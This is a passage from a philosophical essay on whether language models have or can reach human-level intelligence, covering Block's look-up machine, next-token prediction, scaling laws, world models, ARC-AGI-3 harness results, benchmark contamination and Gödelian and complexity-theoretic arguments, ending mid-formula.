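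In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a simpler machine than Searle's. Its programmers list every conversation that could take place within a fixed time and choose a sensible reply at every point. The machine finds the conversation so far in the list and prints the chosen reply. It would pass any typed test of that length, but it only looks things up, and any intelligence in the replies belongs to the programmers. The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised this objection to Chen and colleagues on both blogs, arguing that a large enough look-up table could handle every task that goes through a keyboard, yet nobody would call it intelligent.

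Nobody could build such a system. Even if only ten words made sense at each point, an interrogator could type a hundred words in 10^100 different ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin replies that size is irrelevant because the example makes a conceptual point, which is that if an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, intelligence is something more than behaviour.

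He is right about that, and a functionalist can agree, because a look-up machine's only inner process is a search, and it has no inner states that function as belief, memory or inference.

It doesn't follow that language models are like Block's machine. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that models memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity for this is limited and they demonstrably produce text absent from their training data. No real system could store every reply, so one that answers well across a huge range of new questions must be working out some of the answers. Maudlin replies that language models show an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

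### Where the behaviour came from

Maudlin's other argument is better, and it is a direct reply to the charge of bias. Shoppers can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant. If they learned that many people had spent years making convincing imitations, and that some might be on the shelves, a glance would no longer be enough, even though the fruit looked the same. Similarly, people who hear a sensible answer from a human know that a human brain produced it, much as their own would have, while they know that a computer's answer came from something that never grew up or went to school. Maudlin thinks it would be irrational to ignore this difference. He adds that he would more readily credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence, because it presumably evolved, so he is not prejudiced in favour of human bodies.

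In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) goes further and denies that there is any evidence to weigh. He argues that stage magicians use methods that can produce only the appearance of magic, so nobody needs to investigate whether a particularly good trick was real. He thinks computers can likewise produce only the appearance of intelligence, because they respond to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meanings. This reasoning works for magic because people know how the tricks are done and that real magic would have to be something else, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how understanding works. Neurons also respond only to physical properties, such as voltage and chemical concentration, yet people understand meanings.

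In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) makes a similar objection. He argues that Chen and colleagues compare people and language models by their outputs, as if both were black boxes, when only people are. Scientists do not fully understand what produces human thought, and intelligence is the only explanation available for it. Engineers built language models and know the principle they run on, the statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci thinks this principle already explains the models' behaviour, so intelligence is not needed to explain it. He would change his mind only if a machine did something that its known mechanism could not fully account for.

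No machine could meet that standard, because a complete account of its mechanism would explain everything it did. People would also fail it if neuroscience succeeded. If researchers traced every word the hospice nurse says to the firing of her neurons, they would have explained how she thinks, and nobody would conclude that she had never been intelligent. A mechanistic explanation rules out intelligence only when the mechanism is plainly too simple to count as intelligent, as in Block's machine.

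In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the original meaning of AGI and relying on benchmark scores that developers can inflate. The paper also describes an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts, even when the material they received clearly flagged the uncertainty. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also wrote a shorter letter to *Nature*, titled "Statistical approximation is not general intelligence".

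The experiment supports the general warning that two systems can reach the same answer in different ways. But it is also a problem for the view that behaviour is the wrong place to look, because the researchers found the difference by observing behaviour beyond the final rating. Chen and colleagues could reply that overconfidence is a common human failing too, and that a fault like this gives no lasting reason to deny models intelligence if later ones lose it.

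### "Just next-token prediction"

Vannacci's account of how language models work is a careful version of the common remark that they only predict the next word. The remark is partly out of date, since next-token prediction is only the first stage of training. The larger mistake is to treat the goal that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does, which Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy".

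The scoring used in that first stage shows why this is a mistake, because it depends only on the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose a text contains "57 × 38 =". One model might predict "2166" because it memorised the line, and another because it multiplied. If both gave the answer the same probability, they would get the same score for it. So the training goal doesn't determine how a model reaches its predictions, and it isn't evidence of understanding either.

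Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) draw a comparison with evolution in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*. They observe that one could call people "just next-child producers", because natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, yet it produced creatures that can do algebra. They admit that the analogy is imperfect, since our ancestors' environment may have been richer than a collection of text. The paper concludes only that a simple goal can produce a complicated system, and does not argue that models think.

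Researchers can find out more by examining trained networks. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should predict "are", although the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner describe work in which researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity. Its verb agreement got worse, which showed that the model had been using that information to choose the verb. In other experiments, models trained only on sentences with the subject next to the verb still got the agreement right when many words separated the two. Verb agreement is much simpler than understanding a dying man's daughter, but these results show that a model can learn a general rule from next-token prediction.

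### Evidence of intelligence, or intelligence itself

Chen and colleagues treat performance both as evidence of intelligence and as what intelligence consists of, without separating the two. They say that people infer intelligence from behaviour, but they also define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks. Feser objects to the definition because a mere simulation of intelligence could satisfy it. He compares it to defining gold as a yellow metal, which would let a miner prove that his pyrite was gold.

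A standard formula of probability theory makes the difference exact. Let *I* be the claim that a system is intelligent, *B* its behaviour, and *H* what people know about how it came to exist. Then

*P*(*I* | *B*, *H*) / *P*(not-*I* | *B*, *H*) = [*P*(*B* | *I*, *H*) / *P*(*B* | not-*I*, *H*)] × [*P*(*I* | *H*) / *P*(not-*I* | *H*)]

The left side is the odds that the system is intelligent, given everything people know about it. Most of the argument concerns *P*(*B* | not-*I*, *H*), the probability that an unintelligent thing with that history would behave so well. This probability is close to zero for a person without a phone. Maudlin would say it is high for a program trained on an enormous amount of writing by intelligent people. On this view, the tiers of evidence are an attempt to lower it. ELIZA's 22 per cent shows that an unintelligent program can sometimes get through a short chat,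 but ELIZA would have no chance of solving a new olympiad problem.

If the performance constitutes intelligence, however, the probability that an unintelligent system performs this well, *P*(*B* | not-*I*, *H*), is zero by definition. Information about how the system works (*H*) then makes no difference, and Block's impossible machine is as intelligent as a person, which is very hard to accept. In the ordinary sense of "intelligence", then, equal performance is evidence of equal intelligence, sometimes strong evidence, and learning how a system works can strengthen or weaken that evidence.

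If AGI is defined only by what a system can do, Block's machine would qualify if it could do the tasks. So would a language model, even if Searle were right that it understands nothing. Chen and colleagues can therefore set aside Block's and Searle's objections if they claim only that current models are AGI in this sense. They still have to show that the models can do almost all the tasks, and Story's and Conner's objections are a stronger challenge to that claim than the Chinese room is.

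The distinction also applies to ethics. A machine might give the daughter the same answer as the nurse without having the nurse's reasons, and she could still use the answer if it was good.

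## The argument that human-level AI needs new methods

Many researchers think a machine could match people, but doubt that making language models larger will produce one. Developers have a good reason for scaling, which is that a model's average error in predicting the next token, *L*, falls fairly regularly as they do it:

*L* ≈ *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from trained models. *E* is the error that would remain however large the model became. Each tenfold increase in *N* divides the second term by the same number, so each improvement is smaller than the last and costs far more.

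Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. But the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, points out that scaling laws are only "empirical observations", so they aren't guaranteed to keep holding. Even if they do, the loss they predict, *L*, measures only how well a model predicts text. Sceptics argue that people have abilities that text barely records and that next-token prediction does little to reward, so a larger model trained in the same way would still lack them.

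One reply is that predicting text very well requires understanding what it describes. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued this in 2023, as Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute recalls in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). If he was right, training a model to predict text does reward understanding, though indirectly. Sutskever has since become more doubtful about scaling and now says the field is back in an "age of research".

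### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who helped to develop the neural networks behind modern computer vision, thinks the main gap is physical understanding. In a lecture reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that current systems seem smart because they handle language well but are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He thinks they need a world model, which predicts the next state of the world, *s*′, from its present state *s* and an action *a* that the system is considering:

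*s*′ = *f*(*s*, *a*)

A system that has *f* can plan by searching through possible series of actions, predicting where each would lead, and choosing the one that ends closest to its goal. In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, LeCun gave the example of planning a patient's treatments to control blood sugar. He said language models have nothing to search through and just produce one token after another. He regards "chain of thought", in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, as a very inefficient substitute.

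Text is also an awkward source for *f*, because it often records what happened without showing what would have happened otherwise. Hospice records might show that patients on high doses of morphine die sooner, because doctors give the most to those who are most ill. A model that learned this pattern could predict deaths well, but anyone who used it to choose a dose might withhold pain relief for no reason. In a report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers, makes the general point that systems that only read or watch typically learn correlations, while those that act can test and revise causal models.

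Text is a slightly better source than this suggests, because it includes the results of many experiments and people's explanations of them. A model can learn from a drug trial it didn't run. But people rarely write down physical details such as how a weak man's weight shifts when a nurse turns him in bed.

LeCun's alternative is to learn from video and other sensor data. He spent about ten years trying to predict video pixel by pixel and, by his own account, essentially failed. Anyone can predict that a pen balanced on a hand will fall if let go, but not in which direction, so a system trained to predict every pixel has to attempt the impossible. His Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) instead turns each scene *x* into a shorter description *h*(*x*) that leaves out unpredictable detail. In outline, training adjusts *h* and a predictor *g* to reduce

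‖*g*(*h*(*x*), *a*) − *h*(*x*′)‖²

where *x*′ is the scene that followed. If *h* gave the same description for every scene, this error would be zero and the system would have learned nothing, so the training also has to prevent that.

LeCun makes an exception for programming and mathematics, where he thinks reasoning is more or less symbol manipulation, so a language model's olympiad medal doesn't count against his view. He has money at stake, because his company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build world models. The companies that sell language models have even more at stake in the opposing view.

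### Learning from few examples

Learner drivers in Florida must complete 50 hours of supervised driving, according to Transformer. Companies that build self-driving cars need vastly more data than that.

However, a teenager has already spent sixteen years finding out how things move. By LeCun's own calculation, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours by the age of four. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres, each carrying roughly one byte a second, which comes to about 10^14 bytes for both eyes. A large language model is trained on about the same amount of text, which a person would need 400,000 years to read. LeCun concludes that text alone will never be enough. But the calculation also suggests that children learn from a lot of data, little of which is text. The comparison is very rough, because one moment's view is nearly the same as the next, and children born blind grow up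 intelligent without any of this data.

The complaint is more convincing when it concerns new tasks. Sutskever, quoted by Mitchell, said models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he sees no easy fix. Chen and colleagues would answer, as they did about the slow chess master, that only the level someone finally reaches matters. That is a fair answer for chess, where a program can play millions of games against itself, but a nurse may meet a dying man's family only once. Language models can pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, but there is disagreement about how far this ability extends to really new tasks.

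### Learning after deployment

Developers normally stop adjusting a model's weights before they release it. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the AAAI panel listed the inability to learn continuously among the shortcomings of current systems, along with the lack of a structured memory of particular episodes like the one people have. A nurse who misreads a patient may do slightly better the next day, but a released model's weights stay the same. Developers could retrain the model every night, but training on new material can damage what a network learned earlier.

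Developers usually work around a model's inability to retain what it learns in use by saving notes and including them in its later input. Notes work well for facts such as a patient's allergies, but less well for tacit knowledge, such as a nurse's sense that someone is dying, because they can hold only what the model can put into words.

### Reliability on unfamiliar problems

Mitchell's main concern is what researchers call jagged intelligence, meaning that a system does some tasks superbly and fails at others that look much the same. Someone who can do advanced mathematics can nearly always do a primary-school problem, but the same is not true of AI. She describes experiments in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller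 than average. The correct total is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count. All the models the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on problems altered this way.

Those models are old by now, and later ones may well handle the kiwi problem. But Mitchell's broader claim, that strange failures have persisted as models have improved, has recent support. In late November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what a user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, though he reported that most feedback on the model was negative.

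Unreliability matters most when nobody can predict where a system will fail. A hospital can plan around a junior nurse who is bad at inserting drips, but it's harder to plan around a colleague who writes excellent care plans for a hundred patients and a dangerous one for the next, with equal confidence in all of them.

### What researchers thought in early 2025

For its March 2025 report, AAAI surveyed its community and found that 76 per cent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Of the 475 people who responded, 67 per cent worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research. About 20 per cent were students, and just over half were in North America.

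The question covered every current approach to AI, although people often cite the result as a verdict on language models. The respondents volunteered to take part and chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55 per cent answered those on reasoning and only 31 per cent those on AI with bodies, so the 76 per cent figure may be based on far fewer than 475 people. Still, many AI researchers were clearly sceptical at the time. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8 per cent also thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, as in the rule-based AI of earlier decades.

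The survey also took place soon after developers began releasing models that reasoned at length before answering, so some respondents may have been thinking of quite different systems from those that followed.

### ARC-AGI-3

The most relevant later evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games made by the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions, so it has to explore an unfamiliar world, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a way to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Ordinary people can solve all the games without specialist knowledge. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how few actions it uses, because ARC Prize wanted to measure how much experience a system needs before it understands something new.

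Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that the best models scored below 1 per cent when the test launched in March 2026. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, said at the time that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize later put the best launch score at 0.50 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 per cent by July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September.

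Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a different harness, the software around a model that determines what the model receives and can keep from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for several settings of "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model works through a problem before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
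|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so the model can reuse earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning effort on OpenAI's harness than with maximum effort on the standard one. An earlier model also gained from the change. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level with the standard harness, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the company's own harness.

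These results suggest that some of the low scores came from models losing track of what they had worked out, rather than from failing to work it out. This is a small-scale version of the problem of learning after deployment. Human players remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, so OpenAI's harness arguably matches human conditions more closely. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and only that harness allows a fair comparison between companies. TNW notes that many people, including its own reporters, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, though the two scores came from different harnesses. The like-for-like rise, from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent in six months, is still remarkable.

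Other companies' models may benefit too. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Opus 5 achieved that score with the company's own harness. The company is describing its own product, but if the result holds up, the 30.16 per cent score reflected the harness as much as the model.

Astra's results count against the sceptics on two of the four gaps. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public before the launch, and had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people. Running on OpenAI's harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. So, at least after its enormous training, it can learn some new tasks from very little experience. Astra also seems to have built world models in roughly LeCun's sense. Its notes recorded where things were, what each control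 did and the order in which to take actions. In separate tests where it could run code, it wrote a program for the maze game that compared its predictions with what it then saw. This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions.

LeCun could reply that the games are more like programming than nursing. In the games, the same move in the same situation always has the same result, which is not true of turning a patient. ARC Prize itself says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus calls the system impressive but says the key question is how robustly it can build such models, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks. ARC-AGI-3 cannot settle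 this now that Astra has almost reached the maximum score, and the next version is not due until early 2027, according to Alberto in *GPT-6 Astra*.

### Why scores can mislead

A model may do well on a benchmark because its training data included the questions, a problem known as contamination. Mitchell gives the example of GPT-4, whose training data ended in 2021. It did exceptionally well on programming problems published before then and much worse on later ones. ARC Prize guards against contamination by scoring models on unpublished games, though developers can still practise on the public ones.

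The questions can also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems. Developers score a model by running tests on the code it writes. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the problems and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so this figure doesn't apply to the whole set. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. In July it estimated that about 30 per cent of the public tasks in a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, were broken.

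A model's score may rise because test answers were in its training data and it memorised them, which makes it look more capable than it is. Scores may also stop rising only because the test rejects correct answers to the remaining questions. Sceptics who point to a plateau therefore need to rule out faulty questions as carefully as enthusiasts need to rule out memorisation.

An AI system can answer a sound question correctly for the wrong reason. Mitchell describes a network that was highly accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, but relied partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler, because photographs of malignant lesions often did. The network would be less accurate on photographs without rulers than it was in testing. Researchers could have caught this by testing it on the same lesions with and without a ruler. Mitchell thinks AI researchers should routinely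 use such controls, as psychologists do with babies and animals.

She also argues that tests of separate tasks reveal little about whether AI can do whole jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because machines would read scans better within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. Good performance at one task did not make the profession unnecessary, but the shortage is weaker evidence about what AI can do, because law, cost and patients' preferences also affect whom hospitals employ.

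### What counts as a present method

Besides enlarging models, developers now reward them for results that a computer can check (reinforcement learning), connect them to tools and give them better harnesses. If "present methods" means only training larger networks to predict text, hardly anyone now argues that they are enough. The sceptics' claim is much stronger if the term covers everything developers currently do, and Astra's results are direct evidence against parts of that claim.

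Some sceptics say these additions support their view. One speaker in a World Science Festival discussion credited most recent progress to the harness and called it "really symbolic AI", because it uses loops, conditions and other classical programming. Marcus, who has long campaigned for systems that combine neural networks with symbolic world models, finds it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that Astra builds such models. He deserves some credit for arguing that symbolic models would be useful. But ARC Prize reports that Astra made up its notation during the games, so nobody had to write those symbols or rules for it. That suggests a trained network can develop symbolic methods for itself, which weakens the case for building them in. This conclusion is tentative because, as Marcus complains, OpenAI has revealed little about how Astra works.

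Sceptics also disagree about how much would have to change. According to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, LeCun expects AGI to come from deep neural networks other than language models, while Marcus thinks deep neural networks will have to be combined with something else. The article argues that a new method need not take long to arrive, since one as important as the current design appeared only nine years ago. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes Altman, the head of OpenAI, betting that there is a new architecture still to be found that would be as big an advance as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Marcus calls this a concession, but Altman could expect a better design and still think AGI is possible without one.

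The view can be tested only if its defenders say beforehand what evidence they would accept against it. A system built on a language model that could plan reliably in unfamiliar physical situations would be strong evidence against LeCun's version. Marcus has named ten requirements for AGI in a bet, although Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticizes several of them for looking more like requirements for superintelligence. A machine's failure to meet a requirement would not show a gap between machines and people if most people could not meet it either.

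A fairer trial would cover the non-physical parts of a trainee nurse's year. A system built with today's methods would read charts, talk to families, face cases unlike any in its training, and improve over the months from a few corrections. If it did as well as the trainees and was no more likely to be confidently wrong, the claim that these abilities need new methods would be false. If systems with larger models and more reinforcement learning kept failing, and a system that learned in some other way passed, the sceptics would be right.

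## The argument that mathematics rules it out

If it were mathematically impossible for a machine to match people, no new method could help. Some theorems do prove that there are things programs can never do. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program would eventually stop or run forever. If someone had such a program, they could use it to build another that takes a program's text, works out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, the new program would stop if and only if it did not stop. This is a contradiction, so the original program cannot exist, however fast the computer or skilled the programmer.

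Several critics have claimed that mathematics rules out human-level AI. Lucas and Penrose relied on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues used the theory of how long computations take, and Landgrebe and Smith used the mathematics of complex systems.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms together with rules of inference that a computer could apply mechanically. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Gödel proved that any consistent formal system *F* that includes basic arithmetic leaves some statements of arithmetic neither proved nor refuted. An appendix to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) restates this classical result. Gödel coded statements and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers could also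 be about proofs. He then built a sentence *G* for which *F* can prove

*G* ↔ "*F* does not prove *G*"

If *F* proved *G*, the proof could be checked within *F*, so *F* would also prove that *F* proves *G*, which contradicts *G*. A consistent *F* therefore does not prove *G*. This is what *G* states, so *G* is true.

In 1961 Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines. Penrose, a mathematical physicist, developed the argument in two books in 1989 and 1994. In outline, it runs:

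1. Suppose some program can prove exactly the truths of arithmetic that a human mathematician can prove.
2. The program's theorems form a formal system, *F*, which is consistent because the mathematician is.
3. So the program cannot prove *G*, the sentence that Gödel's method produces for *F*.
4. The mathematician can see that *G* is true.
5. So the mathematician can prove something that the program cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

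The problem is in step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows that *G* is true if *F* is consistent, but *F* can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that *G* is true, the mathematician has to know that *F* is consistent, and Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. She therefore does better than the program only if she knows that the program describing all her mathematical reasoning will never produce a contradiction. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to an earlier version of the argument in 1960.

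It is hard to see how anyone could know that a program describing a whole mathematician is consistent. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he thought were truths of logic, until Bertrand Russell showed him in 1902 that they led to a contradiction. The program would be far more complicated than Frege's axioms. There is also no general method for checking consistency. Rice's theorem, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* proves, states that no procedure can determine for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all such functions have it or none do. Some of these functions produce contradictions and others don't, so the theorem applies to consistency. Lucas could reply that people recognise consistency without following a procedure, but that assumes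 what his argument was supposed to prove.

Lucas replied that people are not inconsistent in the way a formal system can be. The usual rules of logic let a system prove anything from a contradiction, whereas people who discover a contradiction give up one of the claims behind it. But programmers can write a program that does the same. Because such a program can later withdraw its claims, the claims it makes at any moment need not form a consistent system, and Gödel's theorem doesn't show that a person can outdo it.

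Penrose tried to avoid the problem by considering only conclusions that mathematicians regard as unassailable after careful checking. This excludes ordinary slips, but mathematicians could be right every time without being able to prove that they always will be. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that people may be machines that cannot find out which machines they are. Gödel doubted that the mind is a machine, but he accepted that a machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist, although nobody could prove it was equivalent.

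People also have blind spots like the program's. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can assert it without contradiction, and so can a computer, but that doesn't make them cleverer than Lucas.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would only identify sentences of arithmetic that a program could not prove. AGI requires the ability to do almost all of the cognitive tasks a human can do, and many of these, such as those in hospice nursing, do not involve proving Gödel sentences. Penrose thinks the same non-computable ability underlies human understanding in general, but he needs a separate argument for that, because Gödel's theorem is about formal proof.

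### A theorem about learning from data

Van Rooij, Olivia Guest and four colleagues accept that human cognition may be a form of computation, but deny that anyone can recreate it in practice. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), they claimed to "formally prove" that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable".

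Roughly, a problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of the input's size, *n*. For an input of size 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million steps. A method that takes 2^*n* steps needs about 10^30, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has ideal conditions for training a machine on examples of human behaviour. The problem she has to solve, which they name AI-by-Learning, appears in full in a critique by the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). She has a maximum length *K* and a way of drawing samples from a distribution *D*. Each sample is a pair (*s*, *b*), where *s* is a situation and *b* is what a person did in it. At the hospice, *s* might include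 the patient's state and his daughter's question, and *b* would be the nurse's answer. Dr. Ingenia must find a description, no longer than *K*, of a program *A* that with probability at least *δ*(*n*) satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

Here *n* is the size of the situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation *s*. The fraction |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like. Both *δ* and *ε* can be small, as long as they do not shrink faster than every power of 1/*n*. So *A* only has to do slightly better than picking at random. If even this is intractable, making a good imitation of a person must be at least as hard.

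The proof is a reduction. It shows that anyone who could solve this problem quickly could also quickly solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which is already known to be hard. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver receives a length limit *k* and pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* zeros and ones and *y* is a single zero or one. The solver is promised that either some efficient program within the limit predicts *y* from *x* every time, or no program within the limit does more than negligibly better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved a result that implies Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, though nobody has proved it.

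The reduction then works roughly like this:

1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give her the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, with each *x* as a "situation" and each *y* as a "behaviour".
3. If a short program predicts *y* perfectly, her method should find one that clearly beats chance. If no short program beats chance, her method cannot find one.
4. Test the program she finds on new pairs. How often it is right reveals which of the two cases holds.
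5. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. If nobody can do that, her method cannot exist.

### Whether human behaviour is arbitrary

Guerzhoy objects that nothing in this proof depends on the examples coming from people. If the pairs were photographs and labels from ImageNet, a large collection of pictures used in computer vision, the same reasoning would show that no one can train a program to label the photographs, but Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton did so in 2012. It would even show that a program cannot learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones by their average brightness, which is trivially easy.

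He traces the mistake to *D*, which in AI-by-Learning means the distribution of human behaviour, but in step 2 means any distribution that a fast program can generate samples from. Dr. Ingenia's method might be excellent at learning from human behaviour and useless on the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case step 3 fails. The proof works if her method has to succeed on every such distribution, but then it shows only that no fast method can learn everything. Computer scientists have known something like that since the 1980s.

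Showing that a problem is hard in general doesn't show that a particular case is hard. Guerzhoy's example is working out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. No one knows a fast method that works for every set, but there is one for sets in which each condition involves only two facts.

Human behaviour is not arbitrary. Chess players make legal moves, and most of what people write is grammatical. Unlearnable data might come from a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that no one can feasibly recover it. Nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour resembles the output of such a function.

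Engineers can take advantage of the structure in human behaviour. Every learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to find some kinds of pattern more easily than others. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet check every part of a picture for the same small features, which suits photographs because an ear looks much the same wherever it appears. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language research, reported a talk in which van Rooij presented her theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers make such assumptions when they choose a network design, though no one has proved that a good enough design for human behaviour exists or that anyone will find it.

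A defender of the proof could argue that people can carry out algorithms, including scrambling ones, so some human behaviour is unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out every algorithm in their heads. If they use pen and paper and the data include their working, the algorithm may be easy for a machine to learn, and easier still if the training data contain a program for it. If a person encrypts a message with a secret random key, no machine could learn to predict the result. Another person couldn't either, so machines wouldn't fall short of people in this respect.

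In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest repeat that human-level AI through machine learning is intractable, and write that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI. They do not discuss Guerzhoy's objection. The closest they come to answering it is a footnote allowing that AI systems may "predict or mimic human performance on well-circumscribed tasks", though not across all domains. That would explain why ImageNet was possible, but it does not defend the proof against the objection, because the proof does not depend on the task being broad, and Perfect-vs-Chance is about predicting a single zero or one.

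Guerzhoy notes, as another possible defence, that van Rooij thinks it matters that the theorem covers only distributions a fast program can sample. This restriction does make the theorem stronger than many older results, which also required the learner to cope with data that no fast program could generate. But a fast program can generate scrambled data, so the theorem still covers cases that are nothing like human behaviour.

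Language models also make the theorem hard to apply to real life. The theorem is about how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so success at any one size cannot strictly refute it. But AI-by-Learning only requires doing slightly better than random choice, and choosing words at random produces gibberish. The models that passed for people in Jones and Bergen's experiments did far better than that.

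Children are an even clearer problem for the argument. If learning to behave like a person from examples were intractable for every learner, no child could do it. Van Rooij and Guest could answer, surely correctly, that evolution has prepared children's brains for the task. But that preparation is an inductive bias, and evolution produced it in a finite time. Engineers may never find one as good, but Guerzhoy argues only that nobody has proved they can't.

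### Peters's gamble

Landgrebe and Smith argue that computers run algorithms and algorithms implement mathematical models, so more computing power does not help where people cannot construct an adequate model. Their argument therefore does not depend on how long computations take. They think people cannot adequately model complex systems, such as organisms, whose parts affect one another, whose behaviour depends on context, and which keep changing in kind. Human beings are complex systems and live among others.

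The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. Let *X*(*t*) be some quantity that varies over time. The process is ergodic with respect to *X* if

lim (*T*→∞) (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* = *E*[*X*]

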